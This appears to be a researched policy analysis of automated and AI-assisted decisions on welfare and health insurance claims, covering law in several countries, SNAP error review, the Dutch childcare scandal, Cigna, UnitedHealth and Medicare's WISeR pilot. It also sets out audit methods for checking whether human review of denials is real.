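The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used to judge loan applicants, and it argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, but it could also matter to any payer that buys a fraud score its staff almost always follow.

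The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. In insurance, the high-risk class covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but not ordinary claims handling. The authority must assign trained staff who can understand the system's output, override it and stop the system, but the act doesn't require a person to make each decision. A program that only follows rules written by people may fall outside the act, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to it.

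These high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council of member states both backed 2 December 2027 for these categories. An agency should check the consolidated text of the act before relying on the later date.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22. A payer may now generally let software make significant decisions alone if the payer informs the claimant, lets her respond and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention when she asks. Many adverse decisions can therefore be issued before a person reviews them. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use health data or other sensitive categories of data.

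The British act treats a decision as solely automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement". Whether involvement was meaningful could be hard to judge in cases like HMRC's child benefit suspensions, which staff made based on incomplete travel records.

Australia has no general rule that a person must make adverse decisions, and its social security law lets the department use computer programs to make them. In November 2024, the government began consulting on a legal framework for automated decisions, which the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to the Privacy Act will require organisations covered by the Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions software makes or substantially assists, and what personal information the software uses. The change does not give claimants a right to have a person decide.

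## Choosing which cases to check before payment

Even where a person makes every decision, an agency may want a second person to check some of them before payment. In SNAP, US states have experienced reviewers look over some caseworkers' decisions and send back any that have errors. No state has enough reviewers to check every detail of every case, so each has to choose what to check. There are two main ways to do this.

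A risk score, based on past audits, ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error. An AI flag points to a specific problem. A language model compares the documents in the file with what the caseworker entered and flags any discrepancy.

Suppose the home care aide applies for SNAP, and the caseworker types her monthly pay as $1,540 when her stub shows $1,450. A risk score might put her case near the top of the list because her rent takes more than half her income. The reviewer would then open her file without knowing where to look, whereas an AI flag would show the two figures side by side. But if she also had a weekend job that she had never mentioned, the AI would miss it, because the omission would not create a conflict within the file.

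The risk score might still pick out her case. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), an analysis of federal audit data, found that high housing costs relative to income help to predict large overpayments because they can be a sign of unreported income, but many poor families simply have high rents. A benefit close to the maximum is also a useful predictor. Such benefits go to households with the least income, so a risk score can concentrate checks on the poorest applicants. *QC Data Workshop* (2026), Better Government Lab's summary of a meeting of analysts from 15 states, reports that most of the analysts had not yet begun correcting their models for bias.

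### What a payment error now costs a state

The federal government used to pay the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under a 2025 law, states with high payment error rates must pay a share from October 2027. Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026) gives the schedule:

| State's payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
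| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, and most of that was overpayment. CBPP, a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the rule, estimates in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* that 35 states and Guam would owe about $9 billion in the first year.

A small reduction in errors near a threshold can save a state a lot of money. Nevada's error rate was 6.22%, and CBPP estimates its bill at about $50 million, which implies roughly $1 billion in benefits. To get below 6%, Nevada would need to cut its errors by about 0.23% of benefits, or $2.3 million a year.

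States with the highest rates have an incentive not to lower them, because those at 13.33% or more get a delay of at least a year. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% and now faces a charge of about $100 million for 2028, which it would have avoided if its rate had stayed the same. A Senate committee has proposed delaying the scheme by a year for all states, but the House version of the bill would leave it unchanged.

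Wrongful denials don't count towards the rate, so a reviewer who can't resolve a flag can ask the household for another document and close the case when none arrives. The state pays no penalty, even if the household was eligible.

### A simulation of both methods

In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated how far each method could reduce states' error rates and how much staff time it would take. The data came from federal audits of a random sample of SNAP households. These audits record the amount of each error, its cause and where in the case it occurred. The risk model was trained on the 2022 and 2023 audits and then ranked cases from 2024. The simulation covered 48 states and Washington, D.C., and 27 of these 49 jurisdictions started with error rates of 6% or higher.

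The simulation used errors that auditors had already found, rather than having an AI tool read files. It sorted these errors by cause into those a tool could detect and those it couldn't, marked 80% of the detectable ones as flagged, and then added false flags.

| Assumption | Risk score | AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | A whole category, such as earned income | One discrepancy |
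| Time per check | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance that the check corrects a real error | 50% | 80% |
| Errors the method can reach | Any in the categories checked | Only those visible in the file |
| Share of flags that are right | Not applicable | 80% |

In the combined method, reviewers checked all the flagged cases first, starting with the riskiest. They then searched the unflagged cases in order of risk. The first row below gives the main result, and the other rows show what happened when a single assumption changed.

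| Scenario | Below 6% with risk scores alone | Below 6% with AI flags alone | Below 6% with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 25 of 27 | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors, not 80% | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors, not 80% | 25 | 17 | 24 |
| AI sees only policy, data-entry and calculation errors | 25 | 14 | 25 |
| AI also sees undisclosed or inaccurate information | 25 | 27 | 27 |
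| Category checks correct 80% of errors, not 50% | 27 | 19 | 27 |

The success of AI flags alone depends heavily on which errors the AI can detect. In California, they quickly brought the error rate below 6%, while risk scores needed about ten times as much staff time to do the same. In Massachusetts, the AI could not detect enough errors to bring the rate below 6%. The combined method avoids this problem because reviewers go on to search the unflagged cases, but in flagged cases they check only the flags and can miss other errors. This is one reason Washington, D.C. narrowly missed the target.

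Combining the two hardly changes how many states reach 6%, so its main advantage over risk scores alone is lower cost. In the 25 jurisdictions where both the combination and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much at the median. But review generally cost far less than even the smallest penalty, so a state facing a $300 million bill should care more about getting below 6% than about which method is cheaper.

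### How much of the saving comes from the assumptions

The assumptions in the simulation strongly favour flags. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag checks 12 an hour:

12 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 7.7 errors corrected an hour

A reviewer working from risk scores checks six categories an hour. If 20% of them contain an error (an invented figure), the result is:

6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 errors corrected an hour

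Ten minutes per category looks too slow. Chohlas-Wood cites one state where experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes, or about 2.5 minutes per category. At that speed, the second figure rises to 2.4 errors an hour, unless faster checks miss more errors. With five minutes per category in the simulation, the median cost ratio fell from about seven to 3.5.

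The share of flags that are correct matters just as much, and the simulation kept it at 80%. If only 20% were correct, a reviewer would fix about 1.9 errors an hour, fewer than with the quick category checks. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer to the rate for real SNAP files.

Still, knowing where in a case to look clearly helps. In one test, Chohlas-Wood gave the risk model perfect information about which cases contained an error. Even then, risk scores alone cost three times as much as the combination, because reviewers had to find the error themselves.

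The simulation also left out wrongful denials and delays, which could be the main harms to applicants. A flag can hold up a correct payment or require a family to produce documents it struggles to find. Of the 38 agencies that answered APHSA's question on trade-offs, 15 said they had already reduced their focus on paying benefits on time. The public audit data exclude households that turned out to be ineligible, so most states started the simulation a few points below their official error rates, which made the target easier to reach.

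### Early results from the states

Michigan's MiCARA tool uses AI and fixed rules to look for errors before a caseworker approves a SNAP case. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. A state official called this "a massive improvement".

MiCARA's early results are small compared with the reduction in errors Michigan needs. CBPP's figures imply that the state issues about $3 billion in benefits a year, with an error rate of 9.89%. To get below 6%, it would have to cut errors by roughly $117 million a year. At its early pace, MiCARA would find $600,000 in errors a year. If each error was a monthly amount that would have continued for a year, the total would be about $7 million, or 6% of the needed reduction. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case.

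Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that gives potential errors a risk score. Its vendor, SAS, reported that the system helped caseworkers identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months. At that pace, they would identify about $1.6 million a year, a good part of the $2.3 million Nevada needs. The state says the system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same technology and expects it to be fully running by early 2027.

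None of these figures measures what the software added, because reviewers would have found some errors without it. Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues, in *Is This Working?*, suggest a simple test. An agency could use its old method to select among even-numbered cases and the new one among odd-numbered cases, then compare the errors found. A week or two might be enough. They also advise states to watch for more denials over missed interviews or missing documents, to see whether a lower error rate came from denying eligible families.

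### From flag to verdict in the Netherlands

A system that only selects cases can do great harm if selection is later treated as evidence. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

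The tax authorities used a self-learning model to score the risk that an application was inaccurate. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher scores, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Lacking citizenship is not evidence that a parent has misstated her childcare costs. But the staff who examined high-scoring applications did not learn why the model had picked them, so they could not reject a bad reason.

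An all-or-nothing rule, which the courts upheld for years, then turned small faults into huge debts. In an example with invented figures, a parent has childcare costs of €10,000. She receives €8,000 in benefit and must pay the other €2,000 herself, but she can prove only €1,500 of her own payments. If the benefit covers 80% of proven costs, she owes:

€500 × 0.80 = €400

Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €8,000.

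The model was not responsible for every false accusation. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. A model without the citizenship input would have selected different families, but the repayment rule would still have ruined many of them.

The government later set up a compensation scheme for the parents. NL Times (2026) reports that in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

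### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding a real problem. The model used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits, and staff could see how each one affected the score. It left out nationality, gender and age, and the city tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

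The first version was still biased. In a trial on past applications, it was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Removing nationality from the inputs does not remove its influence if other inputs are correlated with it.

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained figures that show how hard it is to define a fair result:

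| Measure for the first model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows bias against Dutch ones. The measures conflict because the groups differed in the share of applications that needed investigation. Dividing the second row by the third shows that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch had nothing to investigate. With a gap like that, making an imperfect model fairer on one measure tends to make it less fair on another. The gap may partly reflect bias, since it depends on the judgement of the city's staff.

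The city chose the second measure, so that each group would bear an equal share of wrongful investigations. In the training data, it gave less weight to past cases in which an applicant with a non-Western nationality had needed investigation, and more weight to similar cases with Western applicants. This nearly closed the gap in wrongful flags between the two nationality groups, but made the model less fair to parents.

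The adjustment didn't prevent bias among new applicants. Between June and August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. With so few applications, chance could explain part of these differences. The model also increased the number of investigations, while the share that found a problem barely changed. More than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so its risk scores were probably far too high. Raising the score needed for a flag could have fixed that problem, but not the new bias.

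Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023 after spending an estimated €535,000. It went back to having caseworkers choose cases, although the city's own tests had found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The pilot did reveal the model's faults before the city relied on it permanently.

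### Rules for using flags

Every flag should include the reason for it. In the aide's case, the flag would show the $1,540 the caseworker entered and the $1,450 on the March pay stub, with a link to the stub. A risk score can't be that specific, but the software can show which features raised the score and which parts of the file to check. Reviewers should never treat the score as a fact about the case. Analysts at the Better Government Lab's workshop recommended directing reviewers to a few key facts instead of the whole case.

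Reviewers must also be free to dismiss a flag. Dismissing one should take no more work than confirming it, because people already tend to accept a machine's suggestion. The agency should record each dismissal and the reason for it. If reviewers dismiss most flags of one kind, such as those about rounded rent figures, the agency should correct the check that produces them or turn it off.

No payment should stop because of a flag alone. Amsterdam's advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates put fraud at about 3% of applications. Suppose that a model flags 80% of the fraudulent ones and only 5% of the others (invented rates). Out of 10,000 applications:

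Correct flags: 300 × 0.80 = 240

Wrong flags: 9,700 × 0.05 = 485

Two-thirds of the flagged applicants would be innocent, even though the model correctly clears 95% of honest applicants. If someone already receives a benefit, the agency should keep paying it while a reviewer checks the flag. Reviews of new applications need a deadline so that they aren't delayed indefinitely. If only the amount is disputed, as with the aide's pay, the agency could pay the lower figure on time, where the rules allow, and add any difference later.

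Finally, reviewers should check a random sample of unflagged cases. Otherwise the agency learns only about the cases its software already suspects, and a later model trained on those reviews will inherit the same blind spots. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 cases and 800 of those contain an error. Reviewers also check 300 of the 9,000 unflagged cases and find errors in 15, or 5%. That suggests about 450 missed errors, so the tool has caught about 64% of the total:

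800 ÷ (800 + 450) = 64%

The 15 missed cases are worth reading closely. If most involve undisclosed jobs, a better document reader won't help, and the agency should change what caseworkers ask in interviews.

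## Making human review of denials real

The value of a human review depends on r, the chance that the reviewer catches an error. This chance can be close to zero even when a licensed doctor signs every denial. Two US health insurers and a Medicare pilot show how this can happen.

### Cigna's batch denials

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, described a system that the insurer calls PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It works on claims for treatment that patients have already had:

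1. Cigna keeps a list that pairs certain tests and procedures with the diagnoses for which it will pay.
2. Software compares the codes on each claim with the list. If they match, Cigna pays.
3. If they don't match, the software puts the claim in a batch of proposed denials for one of the company's doctors.
4. The doctor signs the whole batch, without having to open any patient's file.

The journalists obtained company records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. All of that reviewing would fit into 100 hours:

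300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

Cigna disputes the account. It says PxDx isn't AI, checks whether clinics used the right codes on common, low-cost procedures, and pays most of the claims automatically. It also says PxDx can't deny anyone care, because the patient has already been treated. That is true, but the patient may still get the bill.

Comparing two codes takes no medical judgement, and a computer does it more reliably than a doctor, so the doctor's signature adds nothing and Cigna is in effect issuing automatic denials. A mismatch may only mean that the clinic typed the wrong code, or that the patient had an unusual but good reason for the test. That reason would be in the clinic's notes, which a doctor signing a batch doesn't read. It would be more honest to drop the signature and ask the clinic to explain the mismatch before denying the claim.

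Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023, arguing that their plans entitled them to a decision by a medical director and that signing a batch of denials does not count as one. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed. The judge did not assess the 1.2-second figure, which comes from the journalists' reading of the company's records.

An auditor can do the same arithmetic for any insurer. Suppose a doctor signs 300 denials an hour, a tenth of the PxDx pace:

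3,600 seconds ÷ 300 denials = 12 seconds each

The table shows how much of a file a doctor could read in the time, at 240 words a minute and without pausing to think.

| Denials an hour | Time for each | Words the doctor could read |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (the reported PxDx average) | 1.2 seconds | 5 |
| 300 | 12 seconds | 48 |
| 24 | 2.5 minutes | 600 |
| 12 | 5 minutes | 1,200 |

If the clinic's notes run to 600 words per file, a doctor who only reads can finish 24 files an hour. If checking the rule and writing a reason take another 2.5 minutes per file, the rate falls to 12 an hour, and 300 denials take 25 hours. If a payer reports that one doctor reviews 300 denials an hour, the doctor is either deciding without reading the notes or not reviewing the denials at all.

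### UnitedHealth's forecasts of care

Reviewers can have enough time and still have no real choice. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, owns naviHealth, which built a program called nH Predict. The program forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, such as the number of days of rehabilitation in a nursing home. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients.

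Ross and Herman (2023), in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, reported that naviHealth's managers set staff a target for 2023. Staff had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days that the program had forecast. For a 20-day forecast, that is less than five hours:

20 days × 24 hours × 0.01 = 4.8 hours

Even an excellent forecast of the average will be wrong by more than that for most individual patients. The target is a little looser if managers apply it to a whole caseload, because an employee with ten such patients then has two spare days to share among them. But if one patient needs ten extra days, the other nine have to leave a total of eight days early.

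Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* summarises a complaint that the families of two dead patients filed against UnitedHealthcare in November 2023. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing home that July, and he lost several appeals. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Dale Tetzloff had a stroke, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. The insurer stopped paying after 20 days. His wife appealed and won, but the insurer stopped paying again after 40 days.

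The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which people often repeat as fact. The figure comes from appeals, of which patients won more than 90%. The complaint estimates that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the accuracy of the remaining denials is unknown.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It told Payerchin that staff use the program as a guide to what help a patient may need and base coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. This is hard to reconcile with the reported target. If employees are judged on how closely they match the forecast, the forecast influences their decisions whatever the official criteria are.

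In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict cut off anyone's care. The suit was still among the legal challenges facing these insurers in May 2026, according to *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (Howie, 2026).

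### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Original Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people, used to require advance approval for very few treatments. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). It extended this requirement to 13 more services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, including steroid injections for back pain, some knee operations and skin substitutes for wounds. The pilot potentially affects about 6.4 million people, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026).

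CMS assigned one technology company to each of the pilot's six states. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains that a doctor can ask the company for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. In Washington, the company is Virtix Health. Its system checks that the patient, doctor and procedure are eligible, and the company then compares the medical records with Medicare's coverage criteria. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* says that AI can only approve a request, and that a physician examines every case it doesn't approve. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that in all six states, a clinician with relevant expertise must review every "non-affirmation", the pilot's term for a denial before treatment.

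On paper, this is the design in which software approves and people deny, but some Washington doctors doubt that it works that way. Jeb Shepard of the state medical association told Howie that these doctors think a trained physician would never make some of the denials they receive. They are inferring this from the outcomes, and a physician who followed the coverage criteria too literally could also make those denials.

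CMS's payment method gives more reason for concern because, under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn money for denying a request that doesn't meet the criteria but earns nothing for an approval. To calculate the payment, CMS starts from the average cost of the service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. The American Hospital Association puts the companies' share of the savings at 10% to 20%, according to the trade association HFMA. According to a Congressional Record text on congress.wiki (2026), the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims have no such financial stake, because CMS pays them for the cost of each review.

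A CMS spokesman said that the companies are "prohibited from compensation arrangements tied to denial rates", according to Moneywise. This fits the published method only if "rates" means the percentage of requests a company denies, because a company that denies more requests still has more denials that CMS might pay it for.

CMS argues that other parts of the method discourage wrongful denials. A company loses its payment if its denial is overturned, either on appeal or after the doctor resubmits the request. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the company pays for each new review. It can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company from the pilot.

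An example with invented figures shows how far this goes. A company would earn $150 for a denial, and each further review costs it $40. A patient who meets the criteria asks for an injection. If the company wrongly denies the request and the doctor gives up, it gains $150. If the doctor resubmits, it spends $40 and approves. With q as the chance that the doctor gives up, the wrongful denial is profitable when:

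150 × q > 40 × (1 − q), or q > 21%

A poor quality score changes this only slightly. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued CMS for records about the pilot, found that low scores cut payments by 5% to 10%. With a 10% cut, the company would earn $135, and the threshold would rise to 23%. The cut also applies to correct denials, so it might matter more to a company that makes many of them. Removal from the pilot is a much stronger threat, if the audits can find the wrongful denials.

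CMS is therefore relying on the reviewing clinicians to resist an incentive their employers have, so the clinicians' own pay and targets matter a great deal. None of this proves that any company has denied care for money.

### What the WISeR records show

EFF's lawsuit has produced most of the public evidence on how the pilot works. CMS released about 1,000 pages in September 2026, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced the release of over 800 others in October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The later batch included letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies within three months of the launch. The table draws on Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

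| Company and state | What CMS complained of | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases had no decision letter, some after 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Cited a late start and technical faults that did not affect clinical review |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |
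| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions | None in the release |

The blank letters are the most relevant to human review. A clinician who has read the file and found that a criterion isn't met can name it in one sentence. When the letter is blank, the doctor can't respond to the reason for the denial, and an auditor can't check it. A blank letter doesn't prove that nobody read the file, though, because the software that prints the letters may have failed.

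The companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but EFF found that one request went unanswered for 83 days. Hospitals in Washington reported in an April survey that patients were waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that the hospitals used to complete in about two weeks. Senator Cantwell's office describes a retired mailman there, Edgerly, whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. WISeR denied his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after he first applied. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher, spent ten hours on the road because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval.

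Virtix acknowledges early delays, which it blames on an unexpectedly high number of requests, but says its average turnaround fell from 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. Yet CMS later ordered it to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Quick automatic approvals may have lowered the average while cases that needed a physician still waited, or performance may have slipped after the eleventh week. The company's figure also leaves out the two to three days that Medicare's regional contractor takes to issue a tracking number for payment.

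Denial rates differ a good deal between states:

- In Texas, about 62% of requests got initial approval, and 84% after a physician's review, according to Washington Post figures in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.
- In Ohio, Innovaccer said in August that it was approving about 80% of cases, in slides published as Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). Before the launch it had told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.
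- In Washington, Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months.

For comparison, Medicare's regional contractors approved just under 75% of the 207,000 requests they received in fiscal 2023 under an older programme for hospital outpatient services, according to PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?*. That programme covers different treatments, so its approval rate is only a rough guide to what is normal.

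The number of denials is less certain. EFF counts more than 20,000 in the first three months, while Terzo gives 5,944. Each figure covers two companies and comes from the released records, but neither source explains the discrepancy.

The Texas figures are the best sign that reviewers there change decisions. Of every 100 requests, 38 did not get initial approval, and physicians then approved 22 of those, or 58%. If they did so before any denial went out, they were overruling the first assessment in most of these cases. But if they approved the requests after a denial, when the patient's doctor objected, the first review was poor and the second corrected it.

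CMS says it monitors turnaround times and that delays can lead to corrective action, according to The Spokesman-Review. Its letters support this, since they set deadlines and, in Innovaccer's case, threatened to withhold payment. As Hanson points out, the letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, published in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, argues that all six companies have failed to meet CMS's standards.

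As of early December 2026, the pilot is still running. The Government Accountability Office concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on federal money for the pilot, but that bill stalled. The current stopgap spending law expires on 11 December, and opponents could try to put the ban into the next one.

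### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a strong bias of this kind when 528 people chose between job applicants with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured the same race in up to 90% of their choices. Claims reviewers also read files about strangers under some time pressure, though their task differs from hiring.

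The evidence from public officials is more mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs after seeing advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm, but this doesn't rule out automation bias, because they could still have deferred too much to both. The third experiment also took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, when Dutch officials had good reason to be wary of algorithms.

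A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced more encouraging evidence from real casework. Staff who answer the county's child welfare hotline see a risk score for each family before they decide whether to investigate, and the fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault and overriding a score sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They had the details of the call and the family's records, so they could form their own view, whereas a doctor signing a PxDx batch has only the mismatch to go on.

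Ben Green (2022) thinks that the usual response to such evidence, another rule requiring human oversight, can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 such policies. He argues first that they ask people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which most research shows people do badly. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can launch a doubtful tool because a person will check its output, and when the tool causes harm, blame falls on that person instead of on the officials who bought it.

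Green's second argument applies well to WISeR. CMS lists clinician review first among its safeguards and cites it in response to concerns about AI denying care. That should reassure people only if the clinicians catch errors, and requiring review doesn't show that they do. Green doesn't want software to deny claims unsupervised, either. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show by experiment that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it.

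His first argument may be too pessimistic about casework, given what happened in Allegheny County. But the hotline staff there had evidence, experience and permission to disagree, and a payer can't assume its own reviewers do.

### What makes a review better

Reviewers should see the evidence before they see the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this kind of design on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Participants who had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, so a payer should expect complaints from staff. In a claims system, the reviewer would read the clinic's notes and the coverage rule, record whether each criterion is met, and only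 then see what the software proposed.

Many systems require a written reason only from reviewers who disagree with the software, which makes agreeing easier. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. A payer should therefore require a written reason for every denial, whoever first proposed it. The reason should name the unmet criterion and the passage in the file that shows it, or the document that is missing.

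The reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the software and look for more evidence, which Michigan's fraud investigators often lacked in practice. Under WISeR, a patient's doctor can discuss the case with one of the company's clinicians, but only as part of resubmitting a request the company has already denied. Calling the doctor before denying the request would often cost less than reviewing it a second time.

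Giving reviewers enough time is the simplest condition and the most expensive. At a hypothetical rate of $120 an hour for a doctor, a 12-second review costs 40 cents and a five-minute review costs $10. A payer can afford the longer review more easily if software approves the well-documented requests and clerks ask for missing documents before a doctor opens the file.

### Four tests for an auditor

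To tell whether a payer's human reviews are real, an auditor needs the system's logs, some test cases and the pay arrangements. The payer's written policy won't show this, because Cigna, UnitedHealth and the WISeR companies all say that proper criteria or clinicians govern the decision.

The first thing to measure is the time per case, from when the reviewer opens the file until she submits the decision. The auditor should look at every case and not just the average. If a reviewer spends 41 minutes on each of ten files and one minute on each of the other 90, her average is a respectable five minutes:

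(10 × 41 + 90 × 1) ÷ 100 = 5 minutes

The logs should also show how many denials the reviewer signed without opening the medical records. That number should be zero for denials based on medical necessity.

The overrule rate is the share of proposed denials that reviewers turn into approvals. It is hard to interpret without an independent estimate of the software's errors. A rate of 1% could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers aren't checking carefully, and the 58% in Texas could reflect careful physicians or a bad first assessment. If an expert panel re-examines a random sample of proposed denials and finds that 10% are wrong, then about 100 of the 1,000 denials proposed in a month would be wrong. If reviewers overruled 20 that month, they caught at most 20 of those 100, so r is at most about 20%.

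Planted errors measure r directly. Airport security services use this method when they project images of fake weapons onto baggage scans to see whether the screener reacts. A claims auditor can take old cases in which the patient clearly met the criteria, attach a proposed denial, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. If reviewers catch 40 out of 100, r is about 40%, and probably between 31% and 50%. For a $20 review and a $2,000 loss, review is then worthwhile when the software's chance of error exceeds:

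$20 ÷ ($2,000 × 0.40) = 2.5%

The auditor should also plant some correct denials, to catch reviewers who overturn every denial. Staff should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are, and the software must block any letter or payment in a test case. At 12 cases an hour, reviewing 100 planted cases takes just over eight hours, which is little time for the most informative number in the audit.

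A variation measures automation bias. The auditor gives the same cases to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and hides the software's recommendation from one group. If reviewers deny 30% of requests without the recommendation and 45% with it (invented figures), the recommendation raises the denial rate by about 15 percentage points. This difference doesn't show which group is right, so an expert panel should decide the cases on which they differ.

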